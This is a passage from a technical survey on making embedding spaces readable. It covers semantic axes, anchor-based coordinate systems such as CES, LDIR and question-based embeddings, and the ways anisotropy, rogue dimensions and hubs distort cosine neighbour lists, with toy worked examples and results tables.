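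The squared error of the predicted ratings is more informative here. The ratings are standardised, so always predicting the average gives an error of about 1. The combined method's typical error was lower than that with GloVe (0.7), but higher with BERT (2.0) and RoBERTa (1.9). So there is reasonable evidence that ratings improved the GloVe axes, but not much that they improved the BERT or RoBERTa axes.

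The ratings helped most where the seed axes were worst. The gain was 27.3 points for the 20% of experiments with the worst seed axes, but only 1.7 points for the 20% with the best. For complexity and formality, where the GloVe seed axes already worked well, the ratings made the axes slightly worse. An adjusted axis also explains the model less directly, because human judgments helped determine its direction and were also used to test it.

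### Directions found without labels

The methods so far derive a direction from two given poles. Researchers can also start with an unnamed direction, such as the one along which a set of vectors varies most. To name it, they rank anchors along it and read those at both ends.

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a method for measuring gender bias. It takes word pairs such as *she* and *he*, subtracts each pair's midpoint from both words' embeddings, and uses principal component analysis to find the direction of greatest variance. The calculation doesn't guarantee that this direction represents gender, so Antoniak and Mimno ranked the whole vocabulary along it and read the ranking to check.

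The method can find the wrong direction if the words are paired badly. Suppose that man = (0, 0), woman = (1, 0), king = (0, 3) and queen = (1, 3), so that the first coordinate is gender and the second is royalty. The pairs *woman–man* and *queen–king* both have the difference (1, 0), and the method finds gender. If the same words are paired as *woman–king* and *queen–man*, the differences are (1, −3) and (1, 3), and the direction of greatest variance is (0, 1), which is royalty. Pairing doesn't affect a semantic axis built by subtracting averages, which is (1, 0) in both cases.

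Ranking the anchors would reveal this error, because *king* and *queen* would be at one end and *man* and *woman* at the other. The choice of positive end is arbitrary, since multiplying a principal component by −1 doesn't change the variance along it.

The difference between two groups of texts can also give an unnamed direction. Engler and colleagues averaged BERT's vectors for positive and for negative film reviews and found the antonym pairs on which the two averages differed most. Negative reviews were further towards *unpleasant* and *tasteless*, as expected, but also towards *sharp* and *endemic*. With 1,763 pairs to choose from, a few odd ones are likely to be near the top. The researchers conclude that BERT is more likely to call a review negative if it represents the review as sharp or endemic, but they did not change the vectors along these axes to see whether the classification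 changed.

A name can also fit the two ends of a ranking but not the items between them. When Erk and Apidianaki ranked 13 animals along the seed axis for size, *mammoth* and *whale* came out largest and *chipmunk* and *hamster* smallest, but *ant* was third largest and *monkey* third smallest. Anyone who saw only the top two and bottom two animals would call the direction "size". *Mammoth* may rank so high because the word is also an adjective meaning "huge".

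Even an entirely correct ranking may fit several names for the direction. If elephants and whales are at one end and ants and bees at the other, the direction could be size, weight, or the difference between mammals and insects. Adding more large mammals and small insects would not settle the question, because they fit all three names. Choosing between the names requires anchors that would rank differently under each, such as a shrew (a tiny mammal) and a goliath beetle (a very large insect).

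The shuffled ratings are another reason for caution. In a space with more coordinates than anchors, some direction will put the anchors in almost any order, including one that looks like a familiar scale. The leave-one-out test that Lucy and colleagues used on their adjectives is a simple safeguard, because a direction that fits only the anchors used to find it will place a new anchor more or less at random.

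## Many anchors together as a readable coordinate system

A neighbour list keeps the few anchors with the highest scores and discards the rest. One can also keep every score. With n anchors, an embedding x then becomes a new vector of n numbers,

s(x) = (cosine(x, a₁), cosine(x, a₂), …, cosine(x, aₙ))

and each coordinate takes its name from its anchor. In the toy example, h has the coordinates 0.95 for *river*, 0.63 for *money* and 0.45 for *shore*. Because they are cosines, they stay the same under rotation, unlike the original coordinates.

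Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, introduced such vectors to compare models, not to explain them. Two separately trained models give the same word unrelated coordinates. But if the angles between words are similar in both models, and both use the same anchors, a word's two relative representations will also be similar. The researchers tested this on about 20,000 words with FastText and word2vec vectors, using 300 random words as anchors. The average cosine between a word's two original vectors was 0.01, and between its two relative representations it was 0.86. Its two lists of ten nearest neighbours shared roughly five or six words.

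The two models' anchors can even be translations of each other. A classifier trained on English product reviews scored an F1 of 82.8 on Spanish reviews embedded by a separate Spanish model when both used relative representations, compared with 43.7 when both used the original vectors. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out that the method depends on such a correspondence between the two spaces. Moschella and colleagues mention readability only in an appendix, where they suggest looking at an anchor to get a sense of what its coordinate means.

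### Wikipedia categories as coordinates

Simhi and Markovitch (2022), in *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization*, made readability the main goal. Their method, Conceptualizing Embedding Spaces (CES), uses the names of Wikipedia categories as anchors. The model that produced the embedding also computes a vector for each name, such as "Disease outbreaks". If all vectors have length 1, every cosine is a dot product, and a single matrix converts an embedding into concept coordinates:

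s(x) = Mx

Each row of M is the vector of one category.

Wikipedia's categories form a hierarchy, with 37 at the first level, 706 at the second and 3,467 at the third. For the sentence "This is now a very contagious virus", the highest-scoring categories at the first level were *mass media*, *people* and *health*, which are too general to be of much use. At the third level they were *viruses*, *infectious diseases* and *disease outbreaks*, but *viral marketing* came fifth. Simhi and Markovitch therefore add detail only where a set of sample texts needs it:

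1. Start with the 37 first-level categories.
2. Compute the concept coordinates of the sample texts and average them.
3. Find the category with the highest average and add its best subcategories, which are those that share the most parent categories with their siblings.
4. Repeat until the set has the desired size.

They mostly used 768 categories, the number of coordinates in their main model, a version of RoBERTa trained to represent whole sentences. With the first ten sentences of the news article as sample texts, the top categories for the virus sentence were *viruses*, *disease outbreaks* and *virus taxonomy*, followed by two about the COVID-19 pandemic. The sentence doesn't mention COVID-19, but those two categories were available because the rest of the article had influenced which categories were selected.

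Because the anchors are texts, the same categories can also show how models differ. For "FC Barcelona", one model's top categories were *government of Spain*, *Spanish people* and *Catalan culture*, while another's were *team sports*, *sports teams* and a category of sportspeople. Cosines between the original vectors confirmed the difference. The first model placed "FC Barcelona" closer to "politics in Spain" than to "Miami Dolphins" (0.57 against 0.42), while the second placed it slightly closer to "Miami Dolphins" (0.79 against 0.75).

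### Random names and a human test

Simhi and Markovitch tested whether the concept coordinates preserve the information in the original vectors by training one classifier on each and counting how often the two agreed. This test is stricter than comparing accuracies. On Ohsumed, a collection of medical abstracts, the two classifiers were 41.5% and 40.4% accurate but disagreed on 31% of the documents. Across seven collections, agreement ranged from 61% to 96% for random forests and from 75% to 98% for nearest-neighbour classifiers.

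But even perfect agreement would not show whether the names fit. Simhi and Markovitch illustrate this with a hypothetical method that keeps the original coordinates and names each one with a random English word. A classifier would work as before, and people could read all the names, but they would learn nothing about the model. CES is open to a similar objection. If the rows of a 768 × 768 matrix M are linearly independent, one can recover the original vector exactly from the concept coordinates, whichever categories the rows stand for.

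They therefore tested the names on people. For each of four collections, they picked two classes and trained a classifier on the original vectors. They then chose ten documents that a random forest had classified correctly and ten that it had got wrong (only seven for Ohsumed). Three graduate students saw neither the documents nor the training data. For each document they saw only its top three concepts, and they had to say which of the two classes it belonged to. The table shows how often the majority of the three agreed with the classifier, in per cent:

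| Collection | Random forest | Nearest class average |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 85 | 80 |
| BBC News | 80 | 75 |
| Ohsumed | 65 | 82 |
| Yahoo | 65 | 75 |

Including the errors makes this a much better test, because someone who always named the true class would agree with the random forest on only half of the 20 documents. Agreement of 80 or 85% therefore means the concepts often led people to the same mistakes as the classifier, as expected if they describe the model's vector and not just the document. The evidence is weaker for Yahoo, where 65% is 13 out of 20 and could easily be chance. The students also chose from only the top 20% of concepts, and this selection presumably favoured those that separate the two classes.

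Simhi and Markovitch repeated the test with three language models in place of the students, and compared CES with a method close to the hypothetical one. This method named each original coordinate after whichever of 10,000 common words had the highest value there. On Yahoo, with the RoBERTa model as judge, agreement with the random forest was 50% using these names and 85% using CES. Across all judges, collections and classifiers, CES beat this method and two related ones in 22 of 24 comparisons.

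### Anchor texts chosen for spread

Wikipedia's category names cover only the subjects its editors thought of. In *LDIR*, Wang, Shen and Huang (2025) instead take their anchors from a corpus of about 6.8 million sentences. They select these anchors by farthest point sampling, which starts with one text and repeatedly adds the text farthest from all those already chosen. This avoids having several coordinates that measure nearly the same thing.

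With 500 anchors, LDIR's vectors keep much of the information that their source encoder, AnglE, represents with 1,024 coordinates. Across seven sets of sentence pairs, the average correlation with human similarity ratings (multiplied by 100) was 82.8 for LDIR and 85.9 for AnglE. With 200 anchors, LDIR scored 82.0. The loss was larger in retrieval (finding the right document for a query), where LDIR scored 46.7 and AnglE 56.2.

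Wang and colleagues nevertheless rate LDIR's interpretability as only medium, because a degree of relatedness is less explicit than the answer to a question. In one of their examples, a paper title about recognising names in morphologically rich languages scores 0.76 with an anchor about recognising names and relations, which is easy to understand. But it also scores 0.53 with an anchor about predicting emotions from dialogues with a tutoring program. That could be because both concern language processing or because both are titles of computer science papers, and the score doesn't show which. Unrelated titles can also score well above zero. A title about an antenna scores 0.39 with the anchor about recognising names, so a reader has to learn which scores count as high.

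One variant of LDIR used four encoders, each trained for a different task (grammar, similarity, sentiment or inference), so that a reader could see in what respect a text resembles an anchor. Its average on three of the similarity sets was 61.4, compared with 81.4 for ordinary LDIR. Measures that people can check by hand did even worse. Scoring the anchors by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, gave an average of 18.0 over all seven sets. So although people can read the anchor texts, the useful part of each coordinate is a comparison that only the encoder can make.

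### Questions as coordinates

A yes/no question can also define a coordinate, and its wording makes clear what the coordinate measures. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) have a language model answer a list of such questions about a text, for example "Does the input mention time?", and record each answer as 1 or 0. These coordinates describe the text as the answering model interprets it. They aren't similarities to anchors, and they don't explain another model's embedding of the text.

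Benara and colleagues used the answers to predict the brain activity of three people listening to stories in a scanner. GPT-4 proposed 674 questions, and a statistical procedure removed the redundant and uninformative ones. For one participant, 29 questions gave slightly better predictions than an established set of 985 features built from word co-occurrences (average correlation 0.122 versus 0.118). Some questions covered properties that topic categories can't express, such as whether a sentence is grammatically complex.

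Wrong answers make a coordinate misleading even when its name is clear. On one set of texts, the models had to identify which were about maths research. They labelled most of the texts as maths research, including ones from chemistry and other quantitative fields, so their accuracy was close to chance. A reader would take this coordinate to mean "maths research", but in practice it means something like "contains numbers and formulas".

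Questions can also be too general to tell texts apart. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, illustrate this with whales and dolphins. "Does it live in water?" also applies to sharks, and "Is it a mammal?" also applies to giraffes, but a question about echolocation picks out whales and dolphins among the animals in their example. Their method groups similar texts and asks a language model for questions that are true of one group but not of its neighbours. It then scores each question by

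quality = share of "yes" answers inside the group − share of "yes" answers outside it

and drops questions that are too similar to a better one.

Asking a language model 10,000 questions about each of 8.8 million texts would have cost about $245,000, even with a cheap model. Sun and colleagues instead trained small classifiers to predict the answers from each text's AnglE embedding, which reduced the cost to $41. The classifiers matched the language model's answers 96% of the time. This also brings the method closer to explaining an embedding, since each coordinate now depends on what a classifier can predict from AnglE's vector.

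### Reading effort

Sun and colleagues measure the effort of reading such vectors by what they call cognitive load. For two texts with 0/1 vectors u and v, it is

u · v = number of questions answered "yes" for both texts

These are the questions someone would have to read to see what the texts have in common. The table gives average loads on the similarity task, along with scores for similarity and retrieval, as Wang and colleagues report them:

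| Coordinates | Number | Similarity | Retrieval | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 28,996 | 56.2 | 24.0 | 6 |
| Questions, method of Benara and colleagues | 10,654 | 65.2 | 17.2 | 1,467 |
| Questions, method of Sun and colleagues | 9,614 | 77.6 | 30.0 | 449 |
| LDIR | 500 | 82.8 | 46.7 | – |
| LDIR, 25 highest scores set to 1, the rest to 0 | 500 | 75.9 | – | 14 |

LDIR's load of 14 is much lower than 449, but the researchers capped it at 25 by fixing the number of ones. The conversion to zeros and ones also lowered the similarity score below that of Sun and colleagues' questions. And the load measures only the number of items, not how hard they are to read. Fourteen questions are easier to understand than fourteen sentences from a corpus, each of which could be related to the text in several ways.

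*Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to reduce how much a person has to read without dropping coordinates. The method divides a corpus into groups, divides these again, and generates questions at each of four levels, with more specific questions at lower levels. Each question also gets a parent, which is the question one level up that is most likely to be answered yes when the lower question is. A computer can then compare texts on the specific questions while a person reads only the parents, which are fewer because several questions share a parent.

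| Level | Questions | Similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 213 | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 861 | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| 4 | 13,914 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |

General questions are enough to judge roughly how similar two sentences are, but finding a particular document requires specific ones. Oda and colleagues consider the third level the best compromise, because the fourth requires much more reading for only slightly better scores. They also reran the method of Sun and colleagues, which scored 79.3 on similarity this time, narrowing the gap between the best questions and LDIR to 3.5 points.

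Replacing a question with its parent can change the explanation. For a pair of texts about low blood pressure, "Is the information provided related to health or medical conditions?" became "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" In an automatic check, the lower question implied the upper one in a little over two thirds of cases for many pairs of levels. A person who reads only the parent questions may therefore see claims that the original answers don't support.

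Oda and colleagues argue that different people may interpret LDIR's dense scores differently, and that sparse yes/no answers are less ambiguous. This is plausible, but the load doesn't measure ambiguity, and they acknowledge that their questions need a fuller evaluation by people. So far, CES has more direct evidence, though its human test was small.

### Properties that people have rated

Human feature norms provide names for the coordinates that come from people rather than from a corpus or a language model. Psychologists collect these norms by asking people to list the properties of a word or to rate it on a fixed set of properties. *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions with Interpretable Contextual Embedding Spaces* (Chronis, Mahowald and Erk, 2023) trains maps from contextual embeddings to three sets of norms. The maps estimate how strongly each property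 applies to a particular occurrence of a word.

They found that a word came out as more agentive (more like something that acts) as a subject than as an object. Nouns came out as more like units of measurement in phrases such as "a beautiful three days" than in the usual word order. Wikipedia categories would probably miss such differences, since the topic stays the same. But like the map from words to dictionary definitions, these maps are trained, so their coordinates are predictions of human judgements and may be unreliable for words unlike those people rated.

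### Too few anchors, similar anchors and missing subjects

When there are fewer independent anchors than original coordinates, different vectors can have the same anchor coordinates. Suppose the only anchors in the toy example are *river* and *money*. Then h = (2, 1, 0) and (4, 5, 2) both have the coordinates 0.95 and 0.63. Their cosines with *shore* are 0.45 and 0.75, so adding *shore* as an anchor would distinguish them. An anchor at (2, 1, 1) wouldn't help, because it is the sum of *river* and *money* and its score can be calculated from theirs.

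Similar anchors also distort comparisons between texts. If A is the matrix whose rows are the anchors, all vectors have length 1, and x and y are two embeddings, then

s(x) · s(y) = xᵀ(AᵀA)y

This is proportional to the original similarity x · y for all vectors only if the anchors are spread evenly, so that AᵀA is a multiple of the identity matrix. Otherwise, properties that many anchors cover count for more. For example, two embeddings that point along (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Their new coordinates also have a cosine of 0 with one anchor at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1), but the cosine rises to 0.5 with three anchors at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1). In POLAR, overlapping axes share a score, but here each similar anchor gets the full score.

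Spreading out the anchors helped in these experiments, though not always by much. Farthest point sampling worked best of the three selection methods for LDIR when there were few anchors, but random selection caught up at 800. Most of the improvement came from the first 200 anchors. In the comparison of FastText with word2vec, random anchors did about as well as spread-out ones. Anchors chosen from the 1,000 most frequent words (after skipping the first 400) did worse, giving about four shared neighbours out of ten in one direction instead of five.

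Random anchors can also fail almost completely. In *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) represented the same sentences in four small language models and tried to match each sentence across models. With random anchors and cosine similarity, the right sentence came first in at most 10% of cases, and usually in under 2%. With learned anchors and a similarity measure that corrects for the uneven spread of the embeddings, it came first in 82 to 96%. Cosine similarity seems to cause most of the failure, because in a separate breakdown learned anchors made little difference when used with cosine similarity.

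The remedy also makes the coordinates harder to read. Each learned anchor is a weighted average of many examples, and the method works best when there are thousands of them. Such an anchor may be an excellent reference point for a computer, but it has no obvious name. Svendsen and colleagues suggest, as future work, limiting each average to a few examples, partly to make the anchors easier to interpret.

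A missing subject is a different problem, and adding more anchors of the same kind doesn't solve it. Simhi and Markovitch left sentiment analysis out of their tests because their categories lacked the necessary concepts. With enough independent categories, the coordinates would still contain whatever the original vector encodes about sentiment, and a classifier could extract it from a weighted sum of hundreds of scores. But a person reading the top three concepts for an angry film review would see only categories about films.

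## How the geometry of contextual embeddings distorts neighbour lists

A list of neighbours is informative only if related vectors have clearly higher cosines than unrelated ones. The antenna title that scored 0.39 with an unrelated anchor about recognising names is a mild example of the problem. In some layers of some models, almost any two words have a cosine above 0.9. Scores this high are hard to interpret, and whatever causes them can also rank the wrong anchor first.

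### A shared offset

The first section used the toy vectors h = (2, 1, 0), river = (1, 1, 0) and money = (1, 0, 1). Adding (10, 10, 10) to all three raises the cosine of h with river from 0.95 to 0.999, and with money from 0.63 to 0.996. River is still closer to h, but the gap between the two cosines shrinks from 0.32 to 0.003. The shifted vectors illustrate anisotropy, the tendency of embeddings to point in similar directions.

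An offset can also change the order of the neighbours. An anchor at (4, 2, 0) points in the same direction as h, so its cosine with h is 1 and it ranks above river. Adding the offset moves the anchor to (14, 12, 10), where its cosine with h is 0.998 and it ranks below river. When the offset is large, the cosine depends mainly on the distance between the two vectors, and (4, 2, 0) is farther from h than river is.

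Semantic axes are less affected, because a shared offset c cancels in the subtraction:

(river + c) − (money + c) = river − money

The direction d is therefore the same as before, and every projection on it shifts by the same amount:

(h + c) · d = h · d + c · d

This shift is zero for c = (10, 10, 10), because c is at right angles to the axis from money to river. For c = (0, 10, 0) it is 7.07, which moves h and river from 0.71 to 7.78 and money from −0.71 to 6.36. The order and the distances stay the same, but all three numbers are now positive, so the sign no longer shows which side a vector is on. Scores that divide by the vector's length, such as the cosines in SemAxis, may not preserve the order or the distances, because the offset also changes the length.

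### Measurements by layer

Ethayarajh measured anisotropy as the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen word occurrences, which would be 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. BERT and ELMo were also generally more anisotropic in higher layers, though BERT's last layer was much less anisotropic than the one before it. Only ELMo's input layer, which ignores context, had an average near zero.

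A cosine therefore means little without the average for its layer. If two random words have an average cosine of 0.99, a cosine of 0.95 between two occurrences of *bank* means that they are less alike than random words. Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the average:

adjusted self-similarity = average cosine between occurrences of the word − average cosine between random words

By this measure, two occurrences of the same word in GPT-2's last layer were hardly more alike than two random words. After a similar adjustment, a single static vector could explain, on average, less than 5% of the variance in a word's embeddings in every layer of all three models. Ethayarajh concluded that the models don't give each word a fixed set of sense vectors, which would be a problem for explanations based on prototypes.

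Subtracting the average helps a reader judge whether the top anchor is close at all. It doesn't reorder a neighbour list from a single layer, because it lowers every anchor's score equally.

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that anisotropy still affects newer models. Its degree varies so much that one model's baseline is no guide to another's. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that in all the Llama models it tested, the average cosine between random words jumps in the second layer and then falls, whereas in GPT-2 it rises late. In *Lost in State Space* (2026), the internal states of Mamba-130M, a small model that uses a running state instead of attention, have an average cosine of 0.9999. At that cosine, the angle between two vectors is about a tenth of what it is at 0.99. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), a study of token embeddings, compares six recent large models and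 finds GPT-OSS-120B about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model.

The choice of measure matters too. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) considers raw cosines unreliable for code models and measures anisotropy in each layer in two ways. One is the average cosine between random pairs. The other is

mean-norm ratio = length of the average vector / average length of the vectors

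This ratio is close to 1 if all vectors share a dominant direction and close to 0 if they cancel out. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) combines the average cosine with IsoScore, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over the dimensions. The two measures can disagree because a large shared offset pushes the average cosine towards 1 without changing the variance. They can also disagree when one coordinate is +100 for half the vectors and −100 for the other half. The average cosine then stays near 0, even though that coordinate almost completely determines which vectors count as similar.

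### Rogue dimensions

If the toy vectors gain a fourth coordinate, so that h = (2, 1, 0, 10), river = (1, 1, 0, 1) and money = (1, 0, 1, 10), the cosine of h becomes 0.73 with river and 0.99 with money. A neighbour search would then label this riverside occurrence of *bank* as financial. On the first three coordinates h is still closer to river, but the fourth contributes 100 of the 102 in the dot product of h with money. Real models have coordinates like this fourth one.

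Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, call such coordinates rogue dimensions. A cosine is a sum over coordinates, so they could measure how much each one adds:

contribution of coordinate i = aᵢbᵢ / (|a| |b|)

They averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, in four contextual models with 768 coordinates each and two sets of static vectors with 300. They also removed the three largest contributors and checked how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones still explained:

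| Vectors | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Share from the largest three | Variation explained without those three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 23.2% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 4.8% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 30.1% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 15.0% |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% | 99.3% |
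| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 29.6% | 95.4% |

The last column matters most for neighbour lists. A large but constant coordinate raises all cosines and has little effect on their order, but a large coordinate that varies widely can decide the order. In BERT's layer 11, most pairs that look similar with all 768 coordinates do not look similar when three are removed.

Timkey and van Schijndel therefore object to treating anisotropy as a property of the whole space. When they repeated Ethayarajh's analyses without the rogue dimensions, the results changed greatly. The 5% figure may reflect a few unusual coordinates more than how words vary, so it is weak evidence against prototypes.

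They also tested whether the models depend on these coordinates as much as the cosines do. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the last layer of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated the cosine had almost no effect. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. Rogue dimensions still have some use, since zeroing one often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary coordinate did.

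Many of them take extreme values at full stops or at the first token of a text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the first tokens of different texts had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. A neighbour search for the first word of a text is therefore likely to return the first words of other texts, whatever they mean.

Krojer and colleagues found no systematic evidence of rogue dimensions in the image tokens they analysed. Some image tokens had extremely long vectors, but in the longest from each of the nine controlled models, the large values were spread over all of the roughly 4,000 coordinates. Cosine similarity ignores length, so this extra length does no harm.

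### Hubs

A hub is an anchor that is among the nearest neighbours of very many unrelated vectors. One can find hubs by counting:

N_k(a) = number of vectors that have anchor a among their k nearest neighbours

In spaces with many dimensions, hubs can arise without any fault in the model. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates this with random points. When the points have 3 coordinates, the distances between them range from almost zero upwards, but when they have 300, nearly all the distances are around 25 and none is below 20. With 300 coordinates, the typical distance between two points is √600 ≈ 24.5, but a typical point is only √300 ≈ 17.3 from the centre. An anchor near the centre would therefore be closer to almost every point than any ordinary anchor, even though it has nothing in particular in common with them.

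Nielsen and colleagues looked for hubs in five language models of about 7 billion parameters, using 50,000 short passages from each of three collections. When they compared passages with each other, some passages were neighbours of many others with unrelated content. When they compared tokens by their unembedding vectors, most hubs were junk, such as long runs of spaces or control characters. In OLMo they were word fragments such as *remn*, *glimp* and *supernat*. (By normalised distance, which ranks neighbours in the same order as cosine similarity, OLMo was the one model without strong hubs among its tokens.)

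The models' next-token predictions had a different kind of hub. In every model, at least one token was among the ten most likely continuations of more than 10,000 passages. These hubs were common tokens, such as *and*, *the* and the comma, which often do come next. Pythia's predictions were right 39% of the time when the top token was a hub and 28% when it was not. Removing these hubs would make the description of a model's predictions less accurate. But in a logit lens readout, they don't help a reader work out what *bank* means in a sentence, because they fit so many sentences.

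Comparing two kinds of vector can also create hubs. Suppose the anchors are *of* = (1, 0, 0), *cat* = (0, 1, 0) and *dog* = (0, 0, 1), and all image tokens share a large first coordinate. A patch showing a cat is (5, 1, 0) and one showing a dog is (5, 0, 1). Both patches have a cosine of 0.98 with *of* and at most 0.20 with the other anchors, so *of* is the best match for both even though it describes neither.

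This resembles the hubs that Krojer and colleagues reported in LatentLens in November 2026, where a few caption embeddings were the nearest neighbours of most image tokens in Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. They removed the hubs by standardising each coordinate, separately for image tokens and captions, using statistics from other inputs. In the toy example, subtracting each side's average, which is the first step of standardising, is enough. The cat patch becomes (0, 0.5, −0.5), and its cosine is 0.87 with *cat*, 0 with *of* and −0.87 with *dog*.

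The earlier scores, 33 to 35% for the two larger models and somewhere between 55 and 62% for Qwen2-VL-7B, are averages over layers. The corrected scores of roughly 50 to 80% are for individual layers, so the exact gain is unclear, even though the judge and the images were the same. The gain must be substantial for the larger models, because their worst layers now score higher than their old averages. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the main change is that scores no longer drop in certain layers.

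Hubs can also be a security problem. In *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai study them as a weakness of encoders that compare images with text, because search engines and automatic evaluations rely on these comparisons.

### Corrections and what they can remove

We can see how corrections differ by using the earlier toy vectors with four coordinates. Suppose that over a large sample, the fourth coordinate has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, while the others each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

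| Correction | Cosine of h with river | Cosine of h with money |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Centring | −0.73 | 0.95 |
| Standardising | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Ranks | 0.77 | 0.63 |

Centring subtracts the average vector, which removes a shared offset but leaves the variance unchanged, so in this case it makes the error worse. Timkey and van Schijndel found the same weakness when they tested corrections by comparing cosines with human ratings of word similarity. Centring helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

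Centring also removes whatever the vectors have in common, even when it is relevant. If the sample contains only film reviews, subtracting the average makes the subject of film harder to find. Likewise, if the average for image tokens came only from photographs of cats, subtracting it would remove much of what identifies a patch as part of a cat.

Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. It worked better than the other corrections in the same tests, improving the match with human ratings in almost all layers of all four models except the early layers of BERT. After standardising, the last layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones, so the apparent loss of word meaning near the output was largely due to the measure.

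Standardising assumes that every coordinate deserves equal weight, so a coordinate that contains only a little noise gets as much influence as one whose variation is meaningful. Unlike cosine similarity and centring, standardising also depends on how the space is oriented. It works on rogue dimensions because they are single coordinates. If the same variation were spread over hundreds of coordinates, dividing each one by its own standard deviation would barely reduce it.

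Replacing values with ranks does not require a sample. Each vector's smallest entry becomes 1, the next 2, and so on, and the similarity is the correlation between the two lists of ranks. A largest entry of 180 then has the same effect as a largest entry of any other size. Ranking improved the match with human ratings in every layer, though often by less than standardising did. It also discards the sizes of ordinary values, and a rogue dimension still tends to get the highest or lowest rank.

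In 2018, Mu and Viswanath proposed a method for static vectors called all-but-the-top, which subtracts the average vector and then removes the few directions of greatest variance. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven directions, which generally worked but failed in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Removing only one direction worked better in RoBERTa, but no number helped much in GPT-2. The method assumes that the directions it removes contain no meaning, which may be false. In a collection of reviews, for example, one of them could separate praise from complaints.

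Whitening makes the vectors vary equally in all directions:

whitened h = Cov^(−1/2) (h − μ)

Here μ is the average vector and Cov is the matrix of variances and covariances. Unlike standardising, whitening also removes correlations between coordinates. But strong correlations may be how a model represents that two things are alike. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, point out that whitening can put all the vectors at right angles to one another if there are at least as many coordinates as vectors. *Toad* would then be no closer to *frog* than *mortgage* is. This can happen with small reference sets, such as 2,000 anchors in a space with 4,000 coordinates.

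Hub-corrected similarity leaves the vectors alone and changes the score. One of the methods that Nielsen and colleagues list, Cross-domain Similarity Local Scaling, computes

score(h, a) = 2 cosine(h, a) − r(h) − r(a)

where r(a) is the average cosine of anchor a with the vectors closest to it, and r(h) is the average cosine of h with its closest anchors. For a given h, r(h) is the same for every anchor and doesn't affect the list. Suppose a hub has a cosine of 0.60 with h and an r of 0.58, while a more specific anchor has a cosine of 0.50 and an r of 0.30. Leaving out r(h), the hub scores 0.62 and the specific anchor 0.70, so their order reverses. The drawback is that an anchor may be popular because it is often right. In a set of outdoor photographs, *sky* correctly describes many patches, but this score penalises it just as it penalises a hub.

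### Whether cosine is the right measure

All of these corrections, apart from the change to the score itself, keep some form of cosine similarity or correlation. But training may give no reason to prefer it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from the fact that a model's next-token probabilities depend on its final vector h and the unembedding vectors u_t only through dot products. For any invertible matrix A, one can replace every u_t with Au_t and h with (A⁻¹)ᵀh, and all the probabilities stay the same. (Adding one constant vector to every u_t doesn't change them either.)

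In the toy example, let h be a final vector and let river and money be unembedding vectors. Multiplying the second coordinate of the unembedding vectors by 4 and dividing that of h by 4 gives river = (1, 4, 0), money = (1, 0, 1) and h = (2, 0.25, 0). The dot products are still 3 and 2, so the predictions are unchanged. But the cosine of h with river falls from 0.95 to 0.36, while its cosine with money rises from 0.63 to 0.70. Two models with identical outputs could therefore rank the neighbours of h in opposite orders.

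In 2024, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus published a related analysis of linear models that learn embeddings by factorising a data matrix. With one form of regularisation (a penalty on large values), rescaling the coordinates leaves the training objective unchanged, so the cosines between the learned vectors are arbitrary. With another form, the cosines are unique but depend on the penalty. These models are much simpler than language models, so the result is a reason for caution about cosines in language models but doesn't show how far off they are.

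Park and colleagues propose choosing the measure by a principle about meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if each can change freely without the other. Male or female and English or French are separable, because *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* cover all four combinations. English or French and English or Russian are not. A causal inner product is a replacement for the dot product that puts the directions of separable concepts at right angles. Under further assumptions, including that separable concepts are independent in words drawn at random from the vocabulary, one such product is

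⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ b

where Cov(u) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. Suppose the vocabulary consists of king = (0, 0), queen = (1, 0), roi = (0.8, 0.6) and reine = (1.8, 0.6). The gender direction is (1, 0) and the language direction is (0.8, 0.6), with an ordinary cosine of 0.8, which suggests that the two concepts have a lot to do with each other. The new product of these directions is 0.

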